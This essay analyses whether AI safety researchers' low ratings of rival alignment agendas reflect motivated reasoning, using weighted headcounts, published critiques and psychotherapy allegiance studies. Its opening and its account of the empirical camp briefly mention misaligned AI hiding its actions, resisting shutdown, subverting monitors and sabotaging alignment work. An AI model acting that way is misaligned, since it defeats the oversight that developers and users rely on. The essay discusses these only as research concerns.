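# Motivated reasoning in AI safety researchers' judgments of rival agendas

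## Why the value put on other people's research matters

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes misalignment as a tendency to act against what developers, users, some community or society intended. A misaligned chatbot may give false information. A more capable system might hide what it has done, or resist shutdown so that it can keep pursuing the wrong goal. Many alignment researchers worry most about future systems far more capable than people, since a misaligned one could take control permanently. The report leaves open whether current research will be enough as systems grow more capable.

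AI safety researchers pursue many research agendas, each with a stated problem, a method and a reason to expect the method to help. They disagree, often sharply, about which agendas do help, and some think most of the others' work contributes almost nothing. Some of these critics also want money and recruits for their own approach, so onlookers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the wish for a conclusion affects how a person seeks and weighs evidence. Whether that suspicion is fair depends partly on what a researcher's rating of a rival agenda measures and how much the rating matters.

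### Counting the people on a problem

People choosing where to give money or work often ask how important, tractable and neglected a problem is. The essay *Evaluation frameworks* explains that these are proxies for how much good one more unit of effort would do. Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities, so returns usually diminish. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* applied this to alignment, arguing that 500 researchers would probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would.

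The number of people already working on a problem is part of the case for joining them. In *Loss of control*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours makes several claims about AI systems that seek power, the last being that work on the problem is neglected and tractable. Writing for the same organisation in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) put the number of people focused on the most important challenges from AI at a few thousand, and thought that was far too few.

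A figure like this is a nominal count: the number of people or dollars on a problem, each counted equally. Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, arrived at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. But a donor who thinks that half of those people are working on something irrelevant will not care much about the 1,100. That donor needs a quality weight for each kind of work, a number, usually from 0 to 1, for how much a unit of effort contributes to solving the problem. Multiplying each group by its weight and adding up gives the weighted count:

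E = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ

Here n is the number of people in a group and w is the group's quality weight. Two people can agree on every n and still get very different values of E. Someone who dismisses a rival agenda sets its w at or near zero, and someone who says that almost nobody works on the hard problem is claiming that E is tiny although the sum of the n's is not.

The weights are much more contestable than the headcounts, but a headcount already contains them, because whoever draws up the list gives a weight of 1 to everyone on it and 0 to everyone else. The choice of list can make an enormous difference. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, from a project that maps the scientific literature, found about 30,000 articles related to AI safety between 2017 and 2022, or some 5,000 a year. Its clusters include data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. A reader worried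 about losing control to future AI would give many of those papers a weight near zero. Other work helps without being labelled AI safety, such as research on inferring a person's goals from behaviour, which computer scientists began long before most of them had heard of alignment.

People also mean different things by "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals: that AI systems reliably do the tasks people set them, that they do not create or worsen harmful social trends, and that they do not end up optimising the world for something undesirable, up to and including a takeover. Research that makes language models state fewer falsehoods serves the second ideal because it reduces misinformation. Someone concerned with takeover may object to the same research, and could even give it a negative weight, since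 it makes the models more competent without making their goals any safer. The argument is conceptual, and Jha and colleagues leave it to future experiments to measure how often such conflicts arise. But it does show that a quality weight depends on how the problem is defined as well as on the work itself, and that two raters may differ because they are rating contributions to different things.

### Leech's estimate

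An older dispute shows how much a count of AI safety researchers depends on whose work is included. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on making AI safe. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that numbers like this left out most of the people whose work was relevant. They covered what Leech called "EA safety": dedicated research groups, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers, many of them close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good. Even for this group, the available lists differed. One had 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and Leech knew that 37 of them were full-time. Another had about 110 researchers who had published in 2019, and a third had 778 names, with many false positives.

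Leech then estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and asked what share of their work was relevant to controlling very advanced systems. The formula was

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where C is the share of AI work that aims at making systems more capable, CS the part of that work which overlaps with short-term safety, S the share of AI work that is about short-term safety directly, and SL the part of short-term safety that carries over to the long-term problem. To allow for the fact that most academics were not trying to solve that problem, Leech marked their relevant work down by 80%, which amounts to a quality weight of 0.2. The academic contribution still came out as at least the same order of magnitude as that of EA safety.

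If we use the low figure of 84,000 academics and assume that only 1% of their work is relevant, a weight of 0.2 gives 168 full-weight researchers, more than the 110 in the published list. A weight of 0.02 gives only 17, which brings back the original picture of a nearly empty field. SL also multiplies both terms of the formula, so if nothing learned from making current systems safe carries over to far more capable ones, the academic contribution is zero however many academics there are. Leech saw this, and wrote that the relevance would be near zero if the short-term and long-term problems were really separate.

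The replies challenged the weight Leech gave to academic research. One commenter thought that alignment probably needs focused attention, that people trying to do something else would rarely help with the core problems, and that EA safety did about 70% of the value-weighted work. The same commenter pointed out that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades and then judged two pieces of recent EA work more significant than any of them, which fits badly with a discount of only 80%. Another observed that nobody would call animal welfare well staffed just because universities employ many people who study animals. Leech conceded that "value weights are clearly better" than headcounts, and had used headcounts because they were easy to get.

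I don't think we should rely much on the estimate's numerical value. Leech warned that the model's average outputs were "not to be trusted" and declared a conflict of interest as a PhD student.

 

The disagreement it exposed is more durable than the figure. Both sides accepted that academia was vast and that most of its AI research was irrelevant. They disagreed about a single parameter, which neither could measure.

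### The main camps

AI safety researchers in different camps tend to value the same research differently. A camp is a loose group of researchers who share an agenda or a view of what makes alignment hard. Each camp has its own idea of the hard problem, the central difficulty in aligning AI far more capable than people. Many researchers fit into more than one camp.

Theorists want to understand minds or agents before trusting anyone to build a very powerful one. Arb Research, which publishes an annual review of technical AI safety, describes the best-known version, agent foundations, as a search for philosophical clarity and mathematical definitions of concepts such as agency, abstraction and decision-making. Researchers in agent foundations hope to learn what it would mean for any optimising system to be aligned, whatever it is made of. They also hope to prove what is impossible and eventually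 to design systems that stay safe while they modify themselves. Other theorists study the brain circuitry behind human social instincts, in case something similar could work in an AI. Theorists think the hard problem is mostly a lack of concepts, because nobody can work out how to give a mind the right goal and keep it there without a precise account of what a goal in a mind is, which doesn't yet exist.

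Empirical researchers work on the models that exist, many of them inside AI companies. Some adjust a model's behaviour through further training. Others try to reverse-engineer its internal computations, or to build monitoring that would work even if the model tried to subvert it. They generally expect dangerous systems to be similar enough to current ones for what they learn now to transfer. For many of them, the hard problem is how to get trustworthy work out of a system when people can no longer check that work themselves, and how to tell good behaviour from behaviour that only looks good under test. One plan is to have AI agents do a growing share of the alignment research and eventually take it over. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could produce badly misleading evidence of safety even if the agents sabotage nothing, because their errors would be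 harder to spot than human ones. *How hard a problem is alignment* is more hopeful. It argues that several older worries do not apply to language models and guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done, though not on track to finish in time.

The remaining camp prioritizes policy or a halt to AI development. Its best-known member is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), he argues that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and will lead to human extinction. If he is right, the urgent task is to stop people from building one. Others in the camp are less certain of extinction and want laws, standards or international agreements. The whole camp thinks the hard problem lies largely with people and institutions, who may build dangerous systems without enough safeguards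 even when they know the risks.

These differences show up in the counts. Arb Research counted more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" working on the further training of models at the companies. Its figure for this one agenda is close to McAleese's total for all technical safety in the same year, so the two counts almost certainly used different rules for which company employees to include. Arb Research also left policy and most work on restraining AI capabilities out of its review. That was a decision about scope, but a reader who assumed the review covered all useful work would in effect give the third camp no weight.

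### Who can set the weights

Suppose, for illustration, that McAleese's 1,100 people consist of 50 theorists, 550 empirical researchers and 500 people in policy and other non-technical work. Anna gives each theorist a weight of 1, each empirical researcher 0.02 and everyone else 0, so her weighted count is 50 + 11 + 0 = 61. Ben gives the three groups weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so his is 10 + 330 + 100 = 440.

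Suppose also that every doubling of quality-adjusted effort brings the same benefit, roughly as the commenter on career value proposed. Benefit then grows with the logarithm of E, and one more person of weight w adds an amount proportional to w/E. An extra theorist is worth 1/61 to Anna and 0.2/440 to Ben, so Anna's figure is about 36 times as large. A factor of 5 comes from her higher opinion of theory, and a factor of about 7 comes from her low opinion of everyone else's work, which makes her estimate of the field's total effort smaller. A low weight on rival work therefore raises the apparent value of one's own, even if one's opinion of one's own work has not changed.

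Anna may be right, but nobody can check her weights against results. Jha and colleagues point out that researchers concerned with takeover do not yet have generally superhuman systems on which to try their methods, so they study stand-ins, and how much a stand-in reveals about superhuman systems is one of the points in dispute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes dividing resources between research directions as a task that is hard to supervise. The paper is about AI agents, but a human grant-maker faces much the same difficulty.

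It can take years of study to judge whether a theorem about idealised agents, or an experiment on a current model, bears on systems that do not exist yet. An outsider could in principle rate the research, but people who put in those years usually end up in a camp. This need not be suspicious, since a researcher who finds one agenda far more promising than the rest has a good reason to work on it. But we would expect experts to have a low opinion of rival work whether that opinion led them to choose their agenda or the choice biased their opinion.

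The ratings affect which research gets funded. A funder who accepts Anna's weights will pay for theorists, while one who accepts Ben's will mostly pay for experiments. The researchers who get funded are the ones who will still be around to advise on the next round of grants.

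## The claim that almost nobody works on the hard problem

Anna is invented, but several researchers have published judgments much like hers. They agree that very few people are working on the part of alignment that matters most, but disagree about who those people are.

### Soares's review of the field

In July 2022, Nate Soares reviewed more than a dozen approaches in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* and concluded that most of them did not address the central problem. Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Yudkowsky and best known for its work on agent foundations.

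Soares was referring to a problem he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to work far outside the situations it met in training, but its alignment will not. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people invented birth control once they were clever enough.

Soares asked whether each plan, if it succeeded, would help anyone keep a system directed at a chosen goal through such a change. He doubted that this was true of eliciting latent knowledge, a plan in which developers train a second system to report the information the first one holds. The first system might gain its new abilities by some route other than training, much as people got most of theirs from culture, in which case more training might not correct it. Its concepts might also become unintelligible to the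 second system. If the second system did keep up with the first, it would be so capable that somebody would have to align it too.

A plan could pass this test without convincing Soares that it would work. He counted John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions as an attempt to solve the real problem, although he disagreed with its key hypothesis that very different minds will form many of the same concepts. He wanted more interpretability research (work on understanding what goes on inside a model) but thought it would solve the hard problem only if it succeeded wildly.

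In a footnote, Soares counted about three MIRI-supported approaches that attacked part of the problem. One more, natural abstractions, might help if it did far better than he expected, and the same was perhaps true of very ambitious interpretability. About two others could make AI slightly safer if someone else solved the core difficulty. At least nine either assumed the problem away or tried to get around it. He estimated that three to six people were making attempts like the MIRI-supported ones.

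Soares was open about the weaknesses of this exercise. He wrote most of it as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, did not show most of them the text, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the proposals. He also disclosed that MIRI funded, or had offered to fund, almost every researcher who passed his test and was doing original work. This overlap could mean that the funding biased his judgment, or only that MIRI used the same test to decide whom to fund.

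A coauthor of one of the rejected proposals, which was about making AI systems truthful, replied that it had never been an attempt on the hard part of alignment. It was meant to promote a norm of truthfulness that would leave society better able to deal with hard problems, and to attract talented people who weren't yet thinking about alignment. The coauthor accepted that Soares could criticise the decision to work on something else, but did not accept "the charge of missing the point". They also could not see the hard part clearly, and feared that tackling it directly too early would produce work that later looked irrelevant.

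### Aschenbrenner's opposite list

Leopold Aschenbrenner came to a similar conclusion in 2023, writing that nobody was "on the ball", though he had very different views about what would help. He thought there were about 300 alignment researchers, counting generously, and perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. OpenAI had about seven people on its team for scalable alignment, meaning alignment that still works when people can no longer check what a model is doing.

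But Aschenbrenner was very sceptical that abstract work on decision theory would get anywhere, because he saw alignment as a machine learning problem that researchers would have to solve with experiments on real models. He had similar doubts about the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that was trying to explain mathematically what neural networks do. He pointed out that almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiment and not from sophisticated theory.

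He thought the AI companies were following the closest thing to a plausible plan. They would improve on training from human feedback for as long as they could, then use AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones. But he found it embarrassing that this was the best plan anyone had. He wanted a far larger effort, on the scale of the moon landing, in which good machine learning researchers would design experiments that resembled the future problem but could be run on current models.

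Aschenbrenner was optimistic about the outcome because he thought so little serious effort had gone into alignment that slow progress was almost no evidence of how hard it was. Soares also thought the problem was only "normally hard" and that the trouble was how few people were working on it. But the two would have directed new researchers to quite different work.

### The 2026 list and the replies

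On 12 June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett wrote in *PSA* that most of the AI safety community does not work on making superintelligent AI share human values or follow human instructions. Their first list of those who did included only ARC (whose executive director is Paul Christiano), probably a new organisation called Sequent, and some scattered people at universities or working independently. They wrote that most other people in AI safety do indirect work, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, or working on policy or control (keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned).

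Nguyen and Barnett later narrowed the post's title from the claim that almost nobody is working on alignment to the claim that almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment. In the edited version of *PSA*, they called the first title "unnecessarily provocative" and explained that they had written the post quickly after talking to someone who assumed that much of the community did this work. They also added parts of Google DeepMind to the list, for research on agent foundations and some on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. They had no strong opinion about exactly which work should count.

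They weren't asking for support for an agenda of their own either. In both versions, they say that neither of them works on alignment and that they are not necessarily calling the situation bad. So not every claim of this kind is a bid for money or recruits.

In the longest reply, a commenter estimated that probably a few hundred people were doing "direct alignment work". The estimate included people researching how to supervise more capable systems, how training generalises, interpretability, and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The commenter thought it was a stretch to say that incremental work wasn't alignment just because it might not scale indefinitely.

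The commenter who wrote this reply shared much of the critics' concern. The commenter considered ARC's research some of the most promising on the conceptual difficulties, and thought that machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists all underrated such foundational work. The commenter also saw "a real chance" that other methods would break down during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, but still thought it would be a huge mistake to conclude that the incremental work doesn't help. A person can therefore think that the hard problem is neglected without treating everyone else's work as nearly worthless.

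The commenter's "few hundred" is also close to Aschenbrenner's 300, but the commenter described it as far from "almost nobody", while Aschenbrenner described his figure as nobody being on the ball.

Other replies questioned whether the list was consistent. One person asked why debate counted when other work on training models did not, since debate wouldn't scale indefinitely either and only produces a training signal. Another suspected that any contact with current frontier models disqualified a researcher. Someone else wondered why MIRI was missing.

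The table compares how these four lists treat some of the main kinds of technical work.

| Kind of work | Soares | Aschenbrenner | Nguyen and Barnett | Commenter on *PSA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations and similar theory | Some of it counts | Very doubtful | Counts, at Google DeepMind | Foundations deserve investment |
| ARC's research | Assumes the problem away | Doubtful | Counts | Among the most promising |
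| Interpretability | Only if far more ambitious | Doubtful if advanced AI is near | Not on the list | Counts |
| Improving training and oversight step by step | Does not count | Closest thing to a plan | Only some debate work | Counts |

Some of the conflict arises because the judgments concern ARC's work at different times. Soares judged its early work on eliciting latent knowledge, Aschenbrenner judged a later and more mathematical project, and Nguyen and Barnett judged its work in 2026. Even so, every row has at least one supporter, and none has everyone's approval. The number of people working on the hard problem could therefore range from zero, if all the dismissals are right, to most of the technical field, if all the endorsements are.

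### The argument step by step

We can write the full argument like this:

1. There is a distinct hard problem in aligning AI far more capable than people.
2. Most current safety work would not help with that problem even if it succeeded.
3. So most current work deserves a quality weight near zero, and the weighted count is tiny.
4. So extra effort on the hard problem is unusually valuable.
5. So this particular agenda deserves support.

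Few people make the complete argument. Nguyen and Barnett only described how people spend their time. Soares wanted many more attempts on the hard problem, including ones he expected to fail, and did not ask everyone to join MIRI's approaches. The argument is still worth testing because readers can easily supply the missing steps.

### Is there a distinct hard problem?

A weak version of this premise has wide support. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains that a person can't reliably oversee a system smarter than they are, because its actions may be too complex to understand and its mistakes too subtle to catch. When the essay appeared, people could still check what models were doing by reading the transcripts. Help from another model was sometimes useful, but only because long transcripts took a lot of reading. If that is right, developers hadn't yet had to solve the oversight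 problem, and their success with those models is weak evidence that they can solve it.

Soares has to claim more than that oversight will get harder. If it got harder gradually, researchers could practise on slightly superhuman systems and learn from what went wrong. The sharp left turn is supposed to be a break that comes with little warning, after which earlier methods stop working. He complained that people kept promising to change their minds once language models turned out to be mysteriously bad at ethics questions, though his view did not predict that they would be. This makes his position coherent but hard to test in advance, since a well-behaved model doesn't count against it and a badly behaved one isn't much evidence for it.

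The claim also depends on how capable an AI the solution has to work for. A commenter on *PSA* distinguished techniques that would work at any level of capability from techniques that would work for the first superintelligent systems. The latter might be much easier to find, and might be enough if those first systems had time to work out how to align their successors. Very few people are working on techniques for any level of capability, but that doesn't show that humans need to find them.

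### Would current work help?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) provides some evidence on whether alignment training carries over from one situation to another. The experiments used older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how the model itself behaved in fictional dilemmas. On one test, its misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should act and why.

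Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful, because it raised the model's score on that test but did not improve the results of separate audits. So two methods that both look successful on a benchmark can differ greatly in how well their effects generalize beyond it.

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) gave a gloomier assessment from inside the same company. Anthropic's interpretability team said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

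In these findings, some training carries over a long way, but much of it doesn't. That counts against both the blanket assumption that making today's models behave better will align their successors and the claim that nothing carries over. But all these results concern transfer between situations for models that people can still study and correct. Failure to transfer even that far is evidence against transfer across larger jumps, but success doesn't show what would happen if a system became far more capable than the people who trained it, which is where Soares expects the trouble.

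Researchers' knowledge can carry over to future systems even when a model's training does not. If a team trains a model to be honest and the honesty disappears in new contexts, the trained behaviour is useless for a future system, but the team has learned something about when training fails. The commenter who counted a few hundred alignment researchers thought that better scientific understanding and measurement could plausibly be most of what matters, and suggested that deliberately building misaligned models to study was perhaps the best way to work on alignment. Lindsey's pessimistic assessment itself came from research on current models.

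Some work could also prevent a disaster without contributing anything to the hard problem. If governments agreed not to build superintelligence, nobody would need to align one for as long as the agreement held. Soares acknowledged that good enough global coordination would be a way to win, though he thought it was nowhere near on track. He was glad that people were trying to get around the problem, but he didn't count them as working on it. That is a fair way to classify their work, but a donor who wants to prevent catastrophe shouldn't read his tally as a list of quality weights, since a plan that gets zero weight for solving the hard problem may deserve much more for avoiding disaster.

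### What a weight of zero can hide

A person who dismisses an agenda might mean that it is irrelevant, that it is unlikely to succeed, or that it does harm. A rough formula keeps these apart:

w = p × r − h

Here p is the chance that the research achieves its own aims, r is how much that success would help, and h is the expected harm. Irrelevant work has an r near zero, and a hopeless attempt on the right problem has a p near zero. If h is zero, w is near zero for both.

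Soares's main complaint was that some agendas would contribute little to solving the hard problem even if they succeeded. He thought the truthfulness proposal would make no progress on it even if everything went well, whereas natural abstractions would help a lot if it worked, but he thought it was unlikely to. Aschenbrenner mainly doubted that the theorists would ever arrive at a solution, because their work was so far from real machine learning systems.

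The distinction affects what a funder should do. Imagine 100 independent agendas, each with a 1% chance of solving the problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

so a funder should be very pleased to have them all, even though each will almost certainly fail. Soares made a similar point without the arithmetic. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas of that kind, he wrote, he would start to think the odds were favourable. A hundred agendas with an r of zero would achieve nothing, however well the researchers did. And if the agendas all depended on the same doubtful assumption, their chances would not be independent and the 63% would be much too high.

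A scale from 0 to 1 cannot record harm, which needs a negative number. Soares worried that some newcomers end up making AI more capable "with a thin veneer of alignment research", and suspected that interpretability would boost capabilities long before it was good enough to help with the hard problem. If a funder believes a project's weight is −0.3 but records it as 0, the project looks like a waste of money, when the funder thinks that paying for it makes things worse. A researcher who calls rival work worthless should be able to say which of these complaints they are making, because evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

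### How much the weights move the conclusion

Anna's figure was so high partly because she thought so little of everyone else's work. A simpler invented field, of 1,000 people, shows how strongly this effect depends on the exact weight. 100 of them work directly on the hard problem and have a weight of 1. The other 900 do related work and have a weight of 0.5. The weighted count is

E = 100 × 1 + 900 × 0.5 = 550

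Now suppose a critic lowers the weight of the 900 from 0.5 to 0.05. The count falls from 550 to 100 + 45 = 145. If the value of one more person on the hard problem is again proportional to 1/E, it rises by a factor of 550/145, or about 3.8, although nobody has joined or left the field or discovered anything.

| Weight given to the 900 | Weighted count | Value of one more person, compared with a weight of 0.5 |
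|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 325 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 190 | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 145 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 100 | 5.5 |

Small disagreements at the bottom of the scale have large effects. Two people who rate the work at 0.1 and 0.05 both think little of it, but the lower rating makes the next person on the hard problem 31% more valuable.

The effect also depends on the size of the group doing the dismissing. If the 900 count themselves at a weight of 1 and cut the weight they give the 100 from 0.5 to 0.05, the weighted count falls only from 950 to 905, and the value of one more person in the large group rises by only 5%. A small camp's case for more support therefore depends much more on its opinion of everyone else than a large camp's does. This follows from the arithmetic and would hold even if everyone in both groups were impartial.

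The rule that value varies as 1/E might also be wrong. It treats all effort as interchangeable once weighted, so 20 people weighted at 0.05 use up the same opportunities as one person weighted at 1. But theory and experiment may depend on each other. If theorists need good experiments to tell which of their ideas apply to real systems, someone with a low opinion of the experimenters has reason to expect less from the next theorist.

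Each new researcher might not contribute less than the one before. Soares guessed that at the previous decade's rate of progress, the theoretical research he favoured would take a century to give people enough understanding to align a mind. He hoped that if fifty people worked on it instead of three to six, one of them might find the crucial idea. If a research direction needs a large group to make progress, adding one person to a nearly empty field may achieve very little, while adding forty could achieve a great deal. A funder can't tell whether a problem is like this just from how neglected it is.

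### From a neglected problem to a favoured agenda

Even if all the earlier steps were sound, they would show only that the problem needs more people, not which agenda those people should join. People who agree that the problem is neglected give very different answers. Aschenbrenner wanted billion-dollar efforts in machine learning. One of Soares's readers took his review as further evidence for formal control, which uses mathematical proof to guarantee how a program behaves, and wished for 10 or 100 times the resources for formal methods. Several people who replied to *PSA* said their own organisations also worked on alignment, and one wrote that the same observation had led them to found theirs.

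It is reasonable to start an organisation because a problem looks neglected, but each of these agendas needs separate evidence that it would work. If anything, neglect is slightly ambiguous evidence, since people may have stayed away because they didn't know about the problem or because they looked at it and saw no way to make progress.

The commenters on *PSA* argued at length about whether theory is the right approach to a problem like this. One thought that theoretical alignment was in a slump because developers had built very capable AI by trial and error, without a general theory of intelligence. This commenter expected alignment to develop the same way. Others pointed to engineering that came before the science. People canned food some fifty years before germ theory explained why it worked, and steam engines preceded thermodynamics by about a century. The main counterexample was general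 relativity, which Einstein derived largely from theoretical principles.

Historical examples can't by themselves decide whether theory should come first, because the people who improved steam engines could learn from the ones that failed. One commenter observed that the explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed only five people. Another argued that understanding lets people get something right on the first attempt instead of stumbling on the answer after many. The case for putting theory first is therefore strongest if developers will get only one try at aligning a superintelligent system, and much weaker if they can survive mistakes with somewhat less capable systems.

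## What motivated reasoning is and how strongly it affects researchers

Experiments can't yet settle whether theory should come first, so people who disagree about it have to rely on judgment. What a person wants to be true can influence their judgment without their noticing. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed many experiments and proposed an explanation of how this happens.

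### How a wish affects reasoning

Kunda distinguished the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, from the goal of reaching a particular one. People with the second goal try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The case is biased because they search their memory for facts and rules that support what they want to believe. They feel objective because they don't realise that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion.

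In an experiment by Kunda and William Klein, participants expected to play a history trivia game with a man who would be either their partner or their opponent. Everyone first saw him get a perfect score on sample questions. Those who expected to play against him rated his knowledge of history lower than those who expected to play alongside him. They also thought that the average student was better at the task and that luck mattered more, both of which make a perfect score less impressive. But they still rated him above average, because they couldn't ignore the score. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, so the two groups had no reason to differ in their prior beliefs.

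If rival researchers behave like this, they will probably call a good result easy, lucky or irrelevant rather than deny that it is good.

People also hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard. In another of the experiments Kunda reviewed, participants read about a study that concluded that caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Those who had reason to dislike the conclusion listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods as less sound. They still recognised which parts of the study were stronger, so even a detailed and discerning critique can be biased.

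Vague criteria make motivated reasoning easier. People are more likely to think they are above average on traits they can define in several ways, and this tendency shrinks when an experimenter gives them a specific definition. In AI safety, "the hard problem" is at least as open to interpretation as most personality traits.

Wanting to be right doesn't reliably prevent motivated reasoning. People make fewer hasty errors when they expect to justify their judgments to others, but only if they know this before they see the evidence. Kunda suspected that a desire for accuracy might even increase bias in someone who also wanted a particular answer, because the extra effort would produce better justifications. Nobody had properly tested this. In research on attitudes to capital punishment, telling participants to be objective did nothing to stop them from judging unwelcome studies more harshly,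 but asking what they would have thought of the same study if it had found the opposite did.

### What else could explain a low rating

In the 1970s, critics objected that prior beliefs could explain every experiment offered as evidence of motivated reasoning. Similarly, several processes other than motivated reasoning could lead a researcher to dismiss a rival agenda.

Motivated reasoning differs from lying. A liar's public rating of a rival agenda differs from their private one, and we would expect the difference to show in confidential messages or in where they put their own money. A motivated reasoner believes the rating and would repeat it in private. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* similarly attributes the preference of therapists who study their own methods to a human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, not to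 a deliberate attempt to skew results. Evidence that a researcher is sincere therefore counts against lying, but not against motivated reasoning.

Ordinary confirmation bias depends on what people expect or the question they are asking, and can occur without any wish for a particular answer. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors’ biases*, studied applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. Each applicant did a programming task in which one simple mistake led to either an expected or an unexpected result, assigned at random. Applicants caught the mistake more often when the result was unexpected. A researcher who dismissed a rival agenda because of confirmation bias would scrutinise its surprising successes but not its expected failures, even if they would be delighted to be wrong. Many AI safety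 researchers would have reason to be, since a rival's success might save their lives too.

Kunda thought that what a person wants to believe might affect their reasoning only by determining which question they ask. Someone who asks "Does this plan miss the hard part?" recalls different facts from someone who asks "How might this plan help?", and ordinary confirmation bias could then lead each of them to the answer their question suggests. If so, it would be very hard to tell motivated reasoning from ordinary confirmation bias by watching someone reason.

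Kunda compared people with similar beliefs but different stakes. Women and men read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Among men, consumption made no difference. A similar study of research agendas would compare researchers with people who know the subject equally well and started with similar views, but have nothing to gain from how the agendas are rated.

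Two people can also disagree honestly because they started with different priors, the probabilities they gave a claim before seeing the evidence. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that results from current models carry over to far more capable ones, and Ben thinks the chance is 60%. A new experiment comes out in a way that is three times as likely if results do carry over. Each should multiply their odds by three:

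Anna: 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, or 25%

Ben: 3/2 × 3 = 9/2, or about 82%

They remain far apart even though both have taken full account of the experiment. If wishful thinking led Anna to treat the result as only 1.2 times as likely, her estimate would rise from 10% to about 12%. The sign of motivated reasoning is therefore how little her estimate changes, not how low it ends up.

Someone who is confident that results don't carry over also has an honest reason to suspect that a surprising experiment went wrong. Kunda acknowledged that the same applies to people who doubt a test indicating that they lack an ability they believe they have. A better sign of motivated reasoning is a rating that changes when the stakes change but the evidence doesn't. If Anna's low opinion of experiments comes only from her priors, losing her job as a theory researcher shouldn't change it.

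A selection effect can produce two hostile camps even if nobody changes their mind or reasons badly. For example, newcomers might each give theory a quality weight of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 and do the same for experiments, with all nine combinations equally common. They join whichever camp they rate higher, and those who rate both the same go elsewhere. The people who become theorists then give theory an average weight of 0.43 and experiments 0.17, and these averages are reversed for the people who become experimenters. On average, each camp rates its own work about 2.6 times as highly as its rival's.

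If selection explained why a researcher dismisses a rival agenda, they would have rated it low before joining a camp and would rate it about the same afterwards. A rating that fell after they joined would fit motivated reasoning better, but wouldn't prove it, because people also learn things when they start working in a field.

### Allegiance in psychotherapy trials

Psychotherapy has a large literature on how researchers' commitments affect their results, because the people who run a trial have often developed or trained in one of the treatments. A prior commitment to one of the treatments or theories being compared is called researcher allegiance. *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Maddox and Berle, 2024) cites a survey that classed 793 of 1,198 trials as allegiant, of which only 25 disclosed the allegiance. Because few researchers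 declare their allegiance, others have to infer it, usually by scoring a published paper for signs such as whether an author invented one treatment or trained its therapists more thoroughly.

*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses. Treatments tended to do better when the researcher favoured them, with an average correlation of .262 between allegiance and outcome. The correlation was similar across treatments, patient groups and ways of measuring allegiance. Allegiance was therefore associated with roughly 7% of the variation in results (.262 squared), much less than the 69% that an influential 1999 study had attributed to it.

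The size of the correlation depended on whether the meta-analysts favoured the idea that allegiance biases results, so research on allegiance may itself be biased by researchers' allegiances.

A correlation doesn't show the direction of influence. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* points out that researchers might prefer a treatment because earlier trials showed that it worked better. They would then get better results with it without any bias. Similarly, an AI safety researcher might think highly of an agenda because it is more promising.

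Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested whether researchers' allegiance to a treatment is connected with its outcomes simply because researchers prefer better treatments. They examined 29 comparisons, from 20 studies, between versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) that work equally well. If that explanation were right, allegiance should have had no connection with outcome in these comparisons, but it explained 12% of the variation. This is good evidence against the explanation, although the results didn't vary much, so 12% of the variation is a fairly small amount. It also relies on the assumption that the versions were equally effective in the particular trials studied.

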